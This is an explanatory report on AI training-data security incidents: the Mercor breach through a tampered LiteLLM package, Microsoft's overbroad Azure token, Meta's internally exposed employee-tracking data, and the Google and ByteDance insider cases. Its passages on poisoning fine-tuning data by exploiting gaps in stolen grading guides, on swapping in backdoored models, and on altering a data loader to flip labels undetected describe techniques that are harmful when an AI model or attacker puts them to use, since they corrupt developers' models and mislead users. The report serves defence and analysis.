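AI developers also share data with the companies they pay to produce training data, and an intruder at one of those companies can reach several developers' secrets at once. In March 2026, an intruder had access for about six days to the systems of Mercor, a San Francisco company that supplies training data to competing AI developers. The intruder got in through a tampered version of LiteLLM, a free software package that lets programs send requests to many AI models.

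### One supplier, several rivals

Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write training tasks and grade models' answers. Developers use the results in fine-tuning. Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta as customers, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) adds Google.

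These developers compete fiercely but hire from the same pool of experts. About 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026).

### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attackers belonged to TeamPCP, a loose hacking group that plants malicious code in free software. They began with Trivy, a tool that scans software for known weaknesses. eSecurity Planet's *Two Arrested in Australia Over TeamPCP Supply Chain Attacks* reports that in February they stole one of the Trivy project's access tokens, which programs use in place of passwords. Trivy's maintainers replaced their credentials, but the attackers reportedly kept some of their access. On 19 March, TeamPCP released a malicious version of Trivy.

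LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy automatically. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), the company's own account, lists three mistakes: the system didn't fix which version of Trivy to use, ran every step in one shared environment, and kept permanent publishing credentials there. The malicious Trivy scanner could therefore read those credentials, and the attackers used them to upload two bad versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index Python programmers install packages from.

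Both versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud keys and other credentials and sent them to the attackers. The first ran when a program loaded LiteLLM, while the second ran whenever Python started, even for an unrelated program.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | TeamPCP steals a Trivy access token |
| 19 March | TeamPCP releases a malicious version of Trivy |
| 24 March, 10:39 UTC | The first malicious version of LiteLLM appears on PyPI |
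| 24 March, by 16:00 UTC | LiteLLM and PyPI have deleted both versions |
| 24–30 March | An intruder has access to some of Mercor's systems |
| 25 June | Mercor announces the end of its investigation and starts notifying the experts affected |

The LiteLLM attack almost certainly happened on 24 March, the date LiteLLM itself gives. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) gives the same date. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to affected experts, also dates the start of the intrusion to 24 March, though it wrongly describes LiteLLM as a code scanner. The Next Web and, by its account, the first lawsuit date the LiteLLM attack to 27 March. They may have confused it with TeamPCP's tampering with a different package, telnyx, which Datadog dates to 27 March.

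Accounts also differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's figure, which most news reports repeat, is about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and counts more than 119,000 downloads. The download rate helps to settle the matter:

119,000 / 40 minutes ≈ 3,000 per minute

119,000 / 152 minutes ≈ 780 per minute

People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, and many of them request a specific older version. The shorter period would require nearly twice the normal traffic, with every download being one of the two new versions. The longer period implies that a little under half of users were downloading the newest version, which is plausible. The two versions were therefore probably available for about two and a half hours.

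Mercor's exposure lasted much longer than either figure. The packages were gone by the afternoon of 24 March, but the intruder kept some access until 30 March, presumably by using credentials the malware had already collected. Mercor has not publicly identified those credentials.

### What Mercor confirmed and what others claim

At first, Mercor confirmed only that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack. Lapsus$, an extortion gang that security researchers believe was working with TeamPCP, then claimed to have as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data. Nolan reports that Mercor didn't answer specific questions about the claim. In June, Mercor (2026) published its findings.

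| Subject | Mercor's statements | Attackers' claims | Lawsuits' allegations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | No figure | Up to 4 terabytes | No separate measurement |
| People affected | A "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts, no employees | A user database | More than 40,000 people |
| Contractors' data | Sensitive personal information | Interview recordings, identity documents | Social Security numbers, biometric data, screenshots |
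| Customers' data | "Very limited" impact | Internal messages and work tickets among the samples | Improper sharing of contractors' data |
| Source code | No mention | 939 gigabytes | No separate measurement |

Some of these accounts are compatible. Forty thousand people would be 0.8% of five million, so Mercor could truthfully call them a very limited subset. The company has not published its own number.

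The claim that four terabytes were stolen is harder to assess. The Next Web describes the figure as something Mercor found, but its breakdown of 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of recordings and identity documents comes from court filings and the hackers. Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's whole campaign took at least 300 gigabytes from more than 1,000 organisations, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*. That estimate is a minimum, so it doesn't disprove the claim. Lapsus$ probably had some of Mercor's data, since it published samples, but the samples don't show how much.

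The total size is also a poor guide to the harm. Video takes up most of the claimed four terabytes, while a customer's complete grading instructions might fit in a few megabytes of text. Mercor acknowledges that customer information was affected but has not described it. Early reports that the intruder took customers' datasets and project details remain unconfirmed.

### Why the data matters

Contractors can change a stolen password but not their face or date of birth. Mercor offered affected experts two years of credit monitoring, which may warn them if someone borrows money in their name but can't undo the theft of a passport scan. If software took the screenshots while contractors worked, the images may also show customers' tasks, so a leak of workers' data could also expose training data.

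Stolen source code could help a later intruder learn where a platform stores its files and how it checks submitted work. The grading methods matter most to AI developers.

Suppose a developer wants its model to give better advice to tenants. A lawyer writes a question and a scoring guide that gives four points for naming the right law, three for the correct deadline, two for mentioning exceptions and one for plain wording. The model writes several answers, a grader scores each one, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones.

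score = points earned / points available

An answer that gets only the deadline wrong scores 7/10. The guide therefore describes precisely what the developer wants its model to learn.

A rival with thousands of these guides would see which skills the developer is working on and how its experts define a good answer. It could apply them to its own model and skip much of the trial and error that produced the guides. The Next Web argues that a training method is harder for competitors to reproduce than a dataset. The rival's advantage probably fades, though, because developers need harder tasks as their models improve.

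Someone planning to poison later data would look for what the guide leaves out. In the example, an answer that met all four criteria would still score 10/10 if it also recommended a particular law firm. The attacker could also copy the usual format and tone so planted examples would not stand out. Dozens of poisoned examples were enough in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, and a few contractors could supply that many. Stolen identity records might help an attacker impersonate those contractors or choose whom to bribe.

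No public evidence shows that anyone has used Mercor's data this way. Mercor's June statements cover only data that the intruder read or copied, and don't address whether the intruder changed anything. A customer that recorded hashes of its deliveries before 24 March could check those files for changes itself.

### What happened afterwards

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. In early April, OpenAI was investigating but had kept its projects running, Google was reportedly assessing its exposure, and Anthropic had made no public comment.

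On 1 April a resident of Hawaii filed the first class action, which accuses Mercor of inadequate security. Mercor eventually faced at least seven, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary of news reports. Some plaintiffs also object to how much data Mercor collected and how it monitored its workers, complaints that don't depend on the theft.

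In August, Australian police arrested two men they accuse of taking part in TeamPCP. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), which had interviewed one of them, reports that he claimed to have left the group's criminal work just before the LiteLLM attack. It also cites an estimate by the security firm CloudSEK that the attack collected secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

Mercor kept growing after the breach. In June it said that all frontier labs had increased their work with it, but according to reports in July, Meta's pause was still in force. Mercor's statement and these reports can both be true only if Mercor wasn't counting Meta. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, writes that the breach "cost it Meta". Even so, Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was 70% higher than a year earlier. In November Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the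 entire economy*, announced $750 million in new investment at a valuation of $20 billion, twice that of October 2025.

Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* that the company now also wants Chinese AI developers as customers. One supplier would then hold the work of even more rivals. The breach has not visibly hurt Mercor's sales, so developers can't rely on the threat of lost business to make suppliers careful. They probably need to write security requirements into their contracts.

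### What would have limited the damage

#### Don't install the newest version automatically

The easiest protection was to pin LiteLLM, which means telling the installer to use one exact version. A lock file does this and also records the package's hash, so the installer rejects a file that someone has swapped. PyPI warns that a plain list of version numbers doesn't protect against swapped files. According to TechInformed's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to compromised LiteLLM packages*, people who used LiteLLM's official ready-made image escaped the March attack because the image pinned its components.

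Engineers have to update eventually, so PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a rule against installing anything less than, say, three days old. Three days is about 28 times as long as the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available. However, a cooldown delays urgent security fixes unless engineers make an exception for them. It also relies on someone else finding the malware first. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, and if everyone waited three days, detection would depend almost entirely on researchers who scan new packages.

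#### Cancel credentials, and make them expire

In October attackers compromised LiteLLM again. This time the company's own system built, signed and published the malicious version, as LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged. The signature was genuine, so checking it would not have revealed the attack.

Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, explains that in May the company had accidentally published a file containing a master key. Staff removed the file but never cancelled the key. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace how the key led to the theft of three access tokens for the company's code. People downloaded the bad version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours, so a three-day cooldown would have stopped this attack as well.

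The same failure had let TeamPCP back into Trivy, where some access still worked after credentials were replaced. Mercor may have had a similar problem between 24 and 30 March. If its credentials had expired within an hour, the stolen copies would have been useless by that evening, unless the intruder had already used them to create new ones. A company that finds malware on a machine should assume that the attackers have every credential the machine held, and cancel all of them that day.

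#### Separate the customers and keep less

Mercor says customers lost little because many of them have its experts work on the customers' own platforms. An intruder on the supplier's servers can't copy tasks and grading guides that never reach them. For customers who use the supplier's platform, the next best arrangement is separate storage for each customer, with its own credentials and encryption key, so that one stolen credential opens only one customer's files. Administrators would have more accounts to manage, and any account with access to every customer's storage would undo the benefit.

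Separation does not protect the contractors, whose records serve every customer, so suppliers need to keep less data about them. A supplier could check a passport once, record the result and delete the scan. It could also delete each interview recording after the hiring decision. According to the attackers' breakdown, recordings and identity documents made up nearly three-quarters of the data they took. Suppliers will have to keep some records to meet tax rules and handle legal disputes, but few of these need to stay on a system connected to everyday software.

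#### Audit the supplier's suppliers

A developer auditing Mercor in February would have had little reason to ask about Trivy, a scanner used by the makers of a package that Mercor used. It would have been more useful to ask general questions, such as whether Mercor pinned its software versions, how long its credentials lasted, how quickly it could cancel them and when it deleted files. After the breach, Mercor audited its outside software, began replacing credentials regularly and hired round-the-clock monitoring.

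Auditors can still miss a forgotten key. After March, LiteLLM brought in two outside security teams and rebuilt its release system, but the leak that caused the October attack happened only weeks later.

### Contractors who work from home

Few of the people who handle a data supplier's data work in its offices. Mercor has offices in San Francisco, New York and London, but its experts work mostly from home on their own computers. An office guard can't stop a relative from reading an expert's screen at home or the expert from photographing it with a phone.

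Monitoring software is one substitute for a supervised office, but the screenshots it collects become another sensitive archive that an intruder could steal. A safer approach is to give each contractor only the current task, inside the customer's own workspace, with a login that requires a physical security key. The contractor could still photograph that task, but the home computer would hold no folder of earlier tasks for malware to copy.

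## Training data left open by its owner: Microsoft in 2023 and Meta in 2026

Mercor's intruder used malware to reach training data, but some owners leave their data open by setting permissions too broadly. Microsoft did this with a storage account that its AI researchers used to share files with the public, and Meta did it with recordings of its employees at their computers.

### Microsoft's link to everything

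In June 2023, the cloud security company Wiz found a Microsoft page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while scanning the internet for exposed storage. Microsoft's AI researchers were using the page to share image-recognition models through a download link to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the whole storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. Wiz also describes the public files as training data, though the page directed visitors to finished models.

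The link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token, text in a web address that gives access to Azure storage. Whoever creates a token chooses which files it covers, what its holder can do with them and when it expires. The creator's browser then signs those choices with the storage account's master key. Anyone with the link can use it without a password.

| Setting | Microsoft's token | What the download page needed |
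|---|---|---|
| Files covered | The entire storage account | The published models |
| Permissions | Full control, including overwriting and deleting | Reading only |
| Expiry | 6 October 2051 | A date when someone would review it |

The token first appeared on GitHub on 20 July 2020, set to expire on 5 October 2021. On 6 October 2021, someone extended it by 30 years, presumably to keep the downloads working. Microsoft cancelled it on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz reported it. If the original token gave as much access as the extended one, the account was open for nearly three years.

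The private files included backups of two employees' work computers. Wiz found that these backups contained passwords for Microsoft services, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 employees. Microsoft (2023) concluded that the link had exposed no customer data and put no other internal services at risk. It didn't mention the passwords, so it is unclear why they posed no risk. The passwords may have stopped working, since both employees had left the company.

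### A leak that could have become tampering

Anyone with the link could also overwrite the models offered for download on the page. The models were in a format that can run commands when a program opens the file. An attacker could have added malicious code to every model in the account and infected the computers of people who trusted Microsoft's page. Replacing a model with a backdoored version would have been harder to notice, because the file would not have needed malicious code.

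Neither Wiz nor Microsoft reported any tampering, but Microsoft didn't say whether it had checked the models for changes. It may not have had the records to reconstruct three years of activity. Azure logs the use of tokens only if the owner turns on logging for that storage account, which costs extra. By default, Azure keeps summary figures for 93 days, and the account may have been open for 1,069 days.

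Hashes listed on the GitHub page would have exposed a changed model, because an attacker with the token couldn't edit that page.

### Why Microsoft missed it

The storage account looked private to anyone who inspected its settings. The creator's browser signs this type of token, so Azure doesn't record its creation and administrators can't list the tokens in circulation. Cancelling one means replacing the master key, which also disables every other token signed with it.

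Microsoft regularly rescans its public code for leaked secrets, and the scanner had flagged this link, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm. Microsoft says it has fixed the cause. It also broadened the check it supplies to GitHub. That check had looked for links to especially sensitive files, such as private keys, and now covers any token that grants excessive permissions or lasts too long.

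Microsoft and Wiz disagree about the underlying problem. Microsoft attributes the exposure to a researcher's mistake and says that Azure had no vulnerability. Wiz considers this type of token unsafe for sharing files outside an organisation. Wiz has a commercial interest in this view because it sells tools that detect such mistakes, but its argument is more convincing, because Azure's design let a researcher give the public full control of an account through a token valid for 30 years without an administrator knowing.

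### Meta's recordings of its staff

In April 2026 Meta began installing software on its US employees' work computers to collect training data, in a programme it called the Model Capability Initiative. The software recorded mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots (Roytburg, 2026). Meta wanted to build AI agents that could use ordinary software. It told staff that AI models still had trouble with drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts, according to the announcement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Employees initially couldn't opt out of the programme.

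Meta employees worried that software recording their screens and keyboards would also collect their passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. More than 1,600 signed a petition in May warning of possible breaches, and the total later passed 1,800. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had assured staff that the programme was "tightly controlled".

There were other warnings before the exposure. Outlook Business (2026) cites a Reuters report from May that the software was collecting more than Meta had told employees and that Meta was storing the data unencrypted. The Star's *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns* (2026) reports that Meta vice president Stephane Kasriel told staff in early June that the company remained confident in its privacy protections, which had gone through several layers of review. Meta let employees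 pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time.

On Thursday 18 June Meta discovered that employees across the company could open the data. Engineers applied a fix within four hours, but it didn't work. The following Monday an engineer warned in an internal notice that the data was still open to everyone at Meta.

WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the notice cited 45,000 tables of data, though that doesn't show how many people were affected. The tables held private conversations, transcripts, prompts and information about employees' performance. One employee said the tables also included personal tax and medical records, according to Quartz (2026). Meta rated the incident 2 on a scale from 0 (most serious) to 5 (least serious) and paused the programme indefinitely.

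### What Meta said about the exposure

Meta said that day it had "no indication at this time" that employees had improperly accessed the data. The statement is weak evidence that nobody did, because the investigation had barely begun. Bosworth told staff the same day that the company still had to "track down every data access and understand it".

At a staff meeting on 2 July, Bosworth said a review indicated that no employee data had been used to train AI, according to The Jerusalem Post. If that is right, no model has learned the private material, so none can repeat it. In mid-September, however, Business Standard wrote that Meta had not explained how it used the data. The programme was still suspended, and Meta had said that participation would be voluntary if it resumed.

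Bosworth first blamed the exposure on misconfigured access control lists, which set out who can open which data. In a later interview, described in The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’*, he said a researcher had put a processed version of the data in the wrong place inside the company. He didn't suspect foul play.

Both explanations can be true, because a copy may have looser permissions than the original. Bosworth said only a handful of people could reach the data before the mistake. Someone who checked only the original storage might therefore have found nothing wrong, even though the whole company could read the copy.

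### Open to the world or open to colleagues

| | Microsoft | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who could get in | Anyone with the public link | Any employee |
| What they could do | Read, change and delete files | Read the data; reports don't mention changing it |
| How long it was open | Up to 1,069 days | At least four days |
| Who raised the alarm | An outside security company | Employees |
| First response | Cancelled the token within two days | Applied a fix within four hours, which failed |

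Microsoft's exposure was more dangerous because it was open to strangers, lasted longer and allowed tampering. Most people who followed the link probably had no reason to look beyond the models, though. Meta's employees had more reason to look around, since the tables might contain a colleague's performance review or a manager's private messages. But Meta can identify and discipline an employee who misuses access if it logged who opened the data.

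Opening data to all employees also makes it easier for outsiders to reach. An intruder who steals any employee's password, or finds an unlocked laptop in an office, may be able to read everything that employee can. Physical security helps by keeping strangers away from those laptops, but it could not have protected Microsoft's files, which anyone could open over the internet.

Encrypting the stored files would not have solved either problem by itself, because storage systems normally decrypt a file for anyone with permission to open it, and in both cases the permissions were wrong. Encryption would have helped more if only a small team had held the key and had also used it to encrypt any copies.

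### How often this happens

Wiz reports that organisations often use tokens with very long or unlimited lifetimes, but gives no figure. The problem also occurs outside AI research. Trend Micro, another security company, found a Microsoft token connected with a software installer that also let people read, write and delete files.

Measuring how often AI data is exposed would be difficult. Owners can't count tokens that Azure never recorded, and outside researchers can find only those that appear in public. Microsoft told Trend Micro that using a token to access other people's data breaks the rules of its bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of security flaws. Researchers who follow those rules can count suspicious links but can't confirm how many of them expose private data.

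Internal exposures are even harder to count, because a scan of the internet won't find them. The public knows about Meta's because employees talked to journalists. Companies could have few public leaks and still fail to restrict training data properly inside their own networks.

### Sharing files without exposing the rest

Microsoft advises applying least privilege to each token and setting it to expire within an hour. Least privilege would have prevented most of the harm in 2023. The one-hour limit works for programs that can request new tokens as needed, but a link on a public download page would stop working within an hour, which is probably why people choose expiry dates decades away.

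Public files are better kept in a separate storage account that contains nothing private, as Wiz recommends. A badly configured token could then expose only files that the owner meant to publish. The token should still be read-only, since a separate account doesn't stop strangers from replacing those files.

Wiz suggests that organisations share private data with partners using a type of token that lasts no more than seven days and is tied to the identity of the person who created it. Another option is to link the token to a policy stored in Azure, so an administrator can cancel it without replacing the master key.

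Security staff also need an inventory of every data store, with its owner, contents and permitted users. At Microsoft, an inventory could have shown that an account used for public downloads also held employees' backups, although it would not have listed the token. Human resources can help keep the inventory current by telling security staff when someone leaves, so that security staff can delete that person's backups or move them to restricted storage.

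Central oversight can prevent some mistakes before anyone publishes a link. Administrators can block access to the master keys so that researchers can't create the type of token Microsoft used. They can then replace the old keys to cancel existing tokens. Researchers would have to use more restricted tokens or ask for help, which might slow their work. Scanning public code is a useful second check, but someone has to review the warnings it marks as false alarms.

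### Controlling copies and collecting less

Meta needed to restrict access by task, so that a researcher studying mouse movements couldn't also open private conversations. The restrictions also have to apply to copies, for example by giving every new table made from sensitive data the same permissions as the original and requiring approval before anyone loosens them. Researchers may find this frustrating when a new table contains only harmless totals, but they can ask for an exception.

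Meta's first fix, a change to the permissions, failed. An engineer could have discovered this simply by logging in with an ordinary employee account and trying to open several of the tables. Meta's privacy review didn't prevent the exposure because, as Bosworth acknowledged, the programme fell short of the standards in that review. Companies therefore need to test the running system as well as approve the plan.

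Not collecting private material is the most reliable protection. The pause button worked only if employees noticed in time that something sensitive was about to appear, and a private message can arrive without warning. Meta could instead have asked volunteers to complete tasks on test accounts filled with made-up records, since a model can learn to use a drop-down menu from a fictional expense form. Many other AI projects do need real records.

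Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that models learn from watching skilled people work, and staged tasks would be somewhat less realistic. But Bosworth later said that the programme had collected too much of the same activity and that variety mattered far more than volume. Meta could therefore probably have recorded much less without losing much of the data's value, which would have left it with less data to protect.

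## Insiders: the Google trade-secret case and the ByteDance intern

Tighter permissions would have prevented the exposures at Microsoft and Meta, but they can't stop people whose jobs require access. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied but did not alter confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers for almost a year while he pursued jobs and investors in China. In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of a model, which it said damaged colleagues' work.

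### How the files left Google

According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding took designs for Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. He did not take training data, but his method would also work on grading guides or a small fine-tuning dataset. It would be far too slow for terabytes of pretraining text.

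According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied material from internal files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs, and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. The Wire China reports that a Google security employee testified at the trial that this copying removed details the monitoring software relied on, such as a document's author and internal folder. Google's systems also recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day.

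| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 May 2022 | Ding uploads the first files |
| June 2022 | A Beijing start-up offers him a job as chief technology officer |
| 29 October 2022 – 25 March 2023 | He stays in China |
| 2 May 2023 | He finishes uploading the main collection, more than 1,000 files |
| 24 November 2023 | He presents his own company to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December 2023 | He uploads more files while in China, which Google notices |
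| 4, 6 and 8 December 2023 | A colleague scans his badge at a Google office in the US |
| 8 December 2023 | A Google investigator questions him by video |
| 26 December 2023 | He resigns |
| About 29 December 2023 | Google learns of the presentation and finds the earlier uploads |
| 6 January 2024 | The FBI searches his home, a day before his one-way flight to Beijing |

The main theft went unnoticed for 587 days after the first upload and nearly eight months after the last. Google found it only because someone outside the company reported the Beijing presentation.

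A Google investigator had called Ding about the files three weeks earlier, at 9 a.m. in California, which was 1 a.m. in China. The investigator later testified that Ding was in a dark room and didn't seem to be at the office. Ding said he had kept the files as evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted them, and the investigator closed the case. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office that day. Google's investigators didn't watch the door camera footage until after the tip, when they saw someone else holding the badge.

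Google's response to the tip also had a gap. It suspended Ding's network access that night, but at 7:30 the next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge. Half an hour later, his laptop logged the deletion of thousands of PDFs. Google locked the laptop half an hour after that. The FBI later found copies in Ding's personal account, so the deletion didn't destroy the evidence. If suspending his account had also barred him from the building and locked his laptop, Ding could not have deleted the files.

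### The verdict and the sentence

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that China's government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stand, but Ding is appealing.

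On 1 September the judge sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts his fine at $2,500, but *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities linked to Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

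The harm to Google is hard to establish. Prosecutors showed that Ding downloaded the files to his own computer shortly before resigning, but offered no evidence that he passed them to anyone. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Even so, it went unnoticed for 19 months, which raises doubts about Google's defences.

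Prosecutors and defence lawyers also disagreed about how well Google had guarded the documents. According to the indictment, Google limited access to employees whose work required it. Ding's lawyers argued that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents and that Google labelled confidential material inconsistently, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The verdict implies that the jury considered Google's precautions reasonable, which is the legal test, but it doesn't establish how many people had access. Narrower permissions would have reduced the number of people who could have stolen the documents, but Ding needed many of them for his job.

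### Which records could have exposed him

| Record | Team that normally holds it | What it could show about Ding |
|---|---|---|
| Badge scans | Physical security | His card entering a US office on three days in December 2023 |
| Door cameras | Physical security | Another person using the card |
| Login addresses | Cybersecurity | His laptop connecting from China |
| File transfers | Cybersecurity | Uploads to a personal account from May 2022 |
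| Travel and remote-work reports | Human resources, managers or a travel office | Whether he had told Google he was abroad |

A badge scan shows where the card is, but someone other than its owner may be carrying it. If the owner's account logs in from China on the same day, the two records together are evidence that someone is lying. Employers don't normally see flights that employees book privately, so travel records help mostly by ruling out innocent explanations. If Ding had reported a trip to China, a login from there would be expected, but a badge scan in California would not.

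According to the indictment, Google already collected badge scans, login addresses and login confirmations in one database. An "Impossible Location Signal" was supposed to notify the security team if someone's badge and computer appeared in different places. The Wire China reports that Google nevertheless failed to flag the mismatch in Ding's case. The public accounts don't explain why. Ding may have used software that disguised his location, or the system may have raised an alert that nobody followed up on.

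The signal may also have produced too many false positives. The colleague who scanned the badge, a former intern of Ding's, testified that employees often scanned badges for each other after Google required them to return to the office in 2023. She said Ding hadn't told her he was raising money for a company. If a security team has learned that most mismatches come from people dodging an attendance rule, it may treat the next one the same way.

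The comparison would have been most useful during the December trip, but the main theft was over by then, so it might have exposed Ding a few weeks earlier without keeping the files inside Google. His five-month stay in China from October 2022 was a better opportunity to stop the theft, because it fell within the period when he was uploading files. The indictment doesn't mention any false badge scans from those months, so a long absence from the office combined with foreign logins might have prompted a manager to ask where he was.

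Some insiders leave none of these records. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Badge records could help identify who entered such a room, but login records would add little.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a company with 1,000 staff flags every login by someone who hasn't scanned a badge that day. Most flagged people will have an innocent explanation, such as forgetting the badge or following a colleague through the door. If the rule wrongly flags 0.5% of staff each day, then over 250 working days:

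1,000 × 0.005 = 5 false alerts a day

5 × 250 = 1,250 false alerts a year

If there is one real case a year and the rule always catches it, only one alert in 1,251 (0.08%) is real. Reviewing the false alerts at 20 minutes each would take one person about 417 hours a year, or more than ten weeks of work. After dismissing hundreds of false alerts, an analyst may well dismiss the real one.

A second signal changes this considerably. Suppose the company raises an alert only if the same person also uploads an unusual number of files to a personal account that day. If 1% of staff do so for innocent reasons, and the two signals are unrelated:

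1,000 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.05 false alerts a day

That is one every 20 working days. The table assumes that the combined rule catches 80% of real cases, but a thief who doesn't upload much on any one day will escape it.

| Rule | False alerts a year | Real cases caught a year | False alerts per case caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login without a badge scan | 1,250 | 1 | 1,250 |
| Both signals, if unrelated | 12.5 | 0.8 | 16 |
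| Both signals, if related | 62.5 | 0.8 | 78 |

The last row is probably more realistic. People who work away from the office may also move files to personal accounts to keep working, and the assumption in this row is that this makes them five times as likely to trigger the second signal. Even then, the analyst gets little more than one false alert a week and has time to investigate it.

False alerts increase with the size of the company. At a company with 160,000 people, the badge rule alone would raise 800 a day, and the combined rule would raise between 8 and 40.

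Neither version of the rule would have caught Ding on the three days when his colleague scanned his card, because both flag only a missing badge scan. Catching him required comparing the location of the scan with that of his network connection. Forgotten badges wouldn't set off that check, so it should raise fewer false alarms, but many companies route employees' connections through another city or country, which makes an honest person appear to be in two places.

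### Privacy, remote work and distrust

A database of badge scans and logins shows when people arrive, where they work and when they travel. Managers could use it to monitor attendance, and an intruder could steal it. A company can reduce both risks by letting only the security team search it, hiding names until two signals match and deleting routine location records after a few weeks. It has to keep file-transfer logs much longer, because in December 2023 Google needed upload records from May 2022.

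Using the same records to track attendance can also weaken security. Employees who can get into trouble for not scanning in have a reason to scan for each other, and when they do, the badge data becomes less reliable evidence of an intruder or a thief.

The simple badge rule doesn't suit remote staff, since every login would trigger it. A company can instead compare their logins with their registered locations. It can also restrict access to its most sensitive datasets to certain rooms, where a login without a badge scan would be suspicious. This restriction would give researchers less flexibility, so it is easier to justify for unreleased grading guides than for a public dataset.

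Monitoring can also make honest employees feel like suspects, and it may burden some groups more than others. The Wire China notes that rights groups criticised an earlier US campaign against Chinese espionage, which included mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin. Checking whether two records contradict each other is fairer than rating people by nationality. But even neutral rules can have unequal effects, as when Google automatically limited network access for employees travelling to China, North Korea or Iran, which mostly affects people with family or business there.

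Distrust also does practical harm, because companies depend on people to report what software misses. An outsider exposed Ding, but a colleague at Google knew he was away, and he had asked her to scan his badge. She might have mentioned it if she could have asked about it in confidence without getting either of them punished.

### The ByteDance intern

Much less is publicly known about the ByteDance case. In October 2024 the company confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with model training in a research project. It had dismissed the intern in August and informed the intern's university and industry bodies. ByteDance said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models.

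Posts on Chinese social media had claimed that the sabotage disrupted more than 8,000 graphics processors and cost tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these figures seriously exaggerated. Chinese media reported in November that the company had sued the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, and a public apology. The amount sought is far smaller than the rumoured loss, which supports ByteDance's account, although companies sometimes sue only for losses they can prove. The former intern reportedly denied responsibility.

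According to reports of an internal notice, ByteDance believed the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its resources and had altered code to attack colleagues' training jobs. Anonymous posts alleged that the intern had also changed the software that feeds data to the model and attended meetings where colleagues tried to find the fault. ByteDance did not confirm these details in its October statement.

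### Why this kind of sabotage resembles poisoning

Altering code can have the same effect as data poisoning, because the model learns only from what the code passes to it. It isn't data poisoning in the strict sense, since the stored training data stays the same. Suppose a saboteur changes the loading program so that it swaps the labels on 1% of examples after reading them from storage. The model would train on the wrong labels, but a defender who checked only the stored data would find that every file still matched its hash and carried a valid signature.

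In both cases, the harm may look like an ordinary failure. Training runs often go badly because of poor settings or faulty machines, so colleagues will probably look for a mistake before they suspect a person. Insiders also avoid the filters that remove most text planted on the web, and their activity looks normal in the logs.

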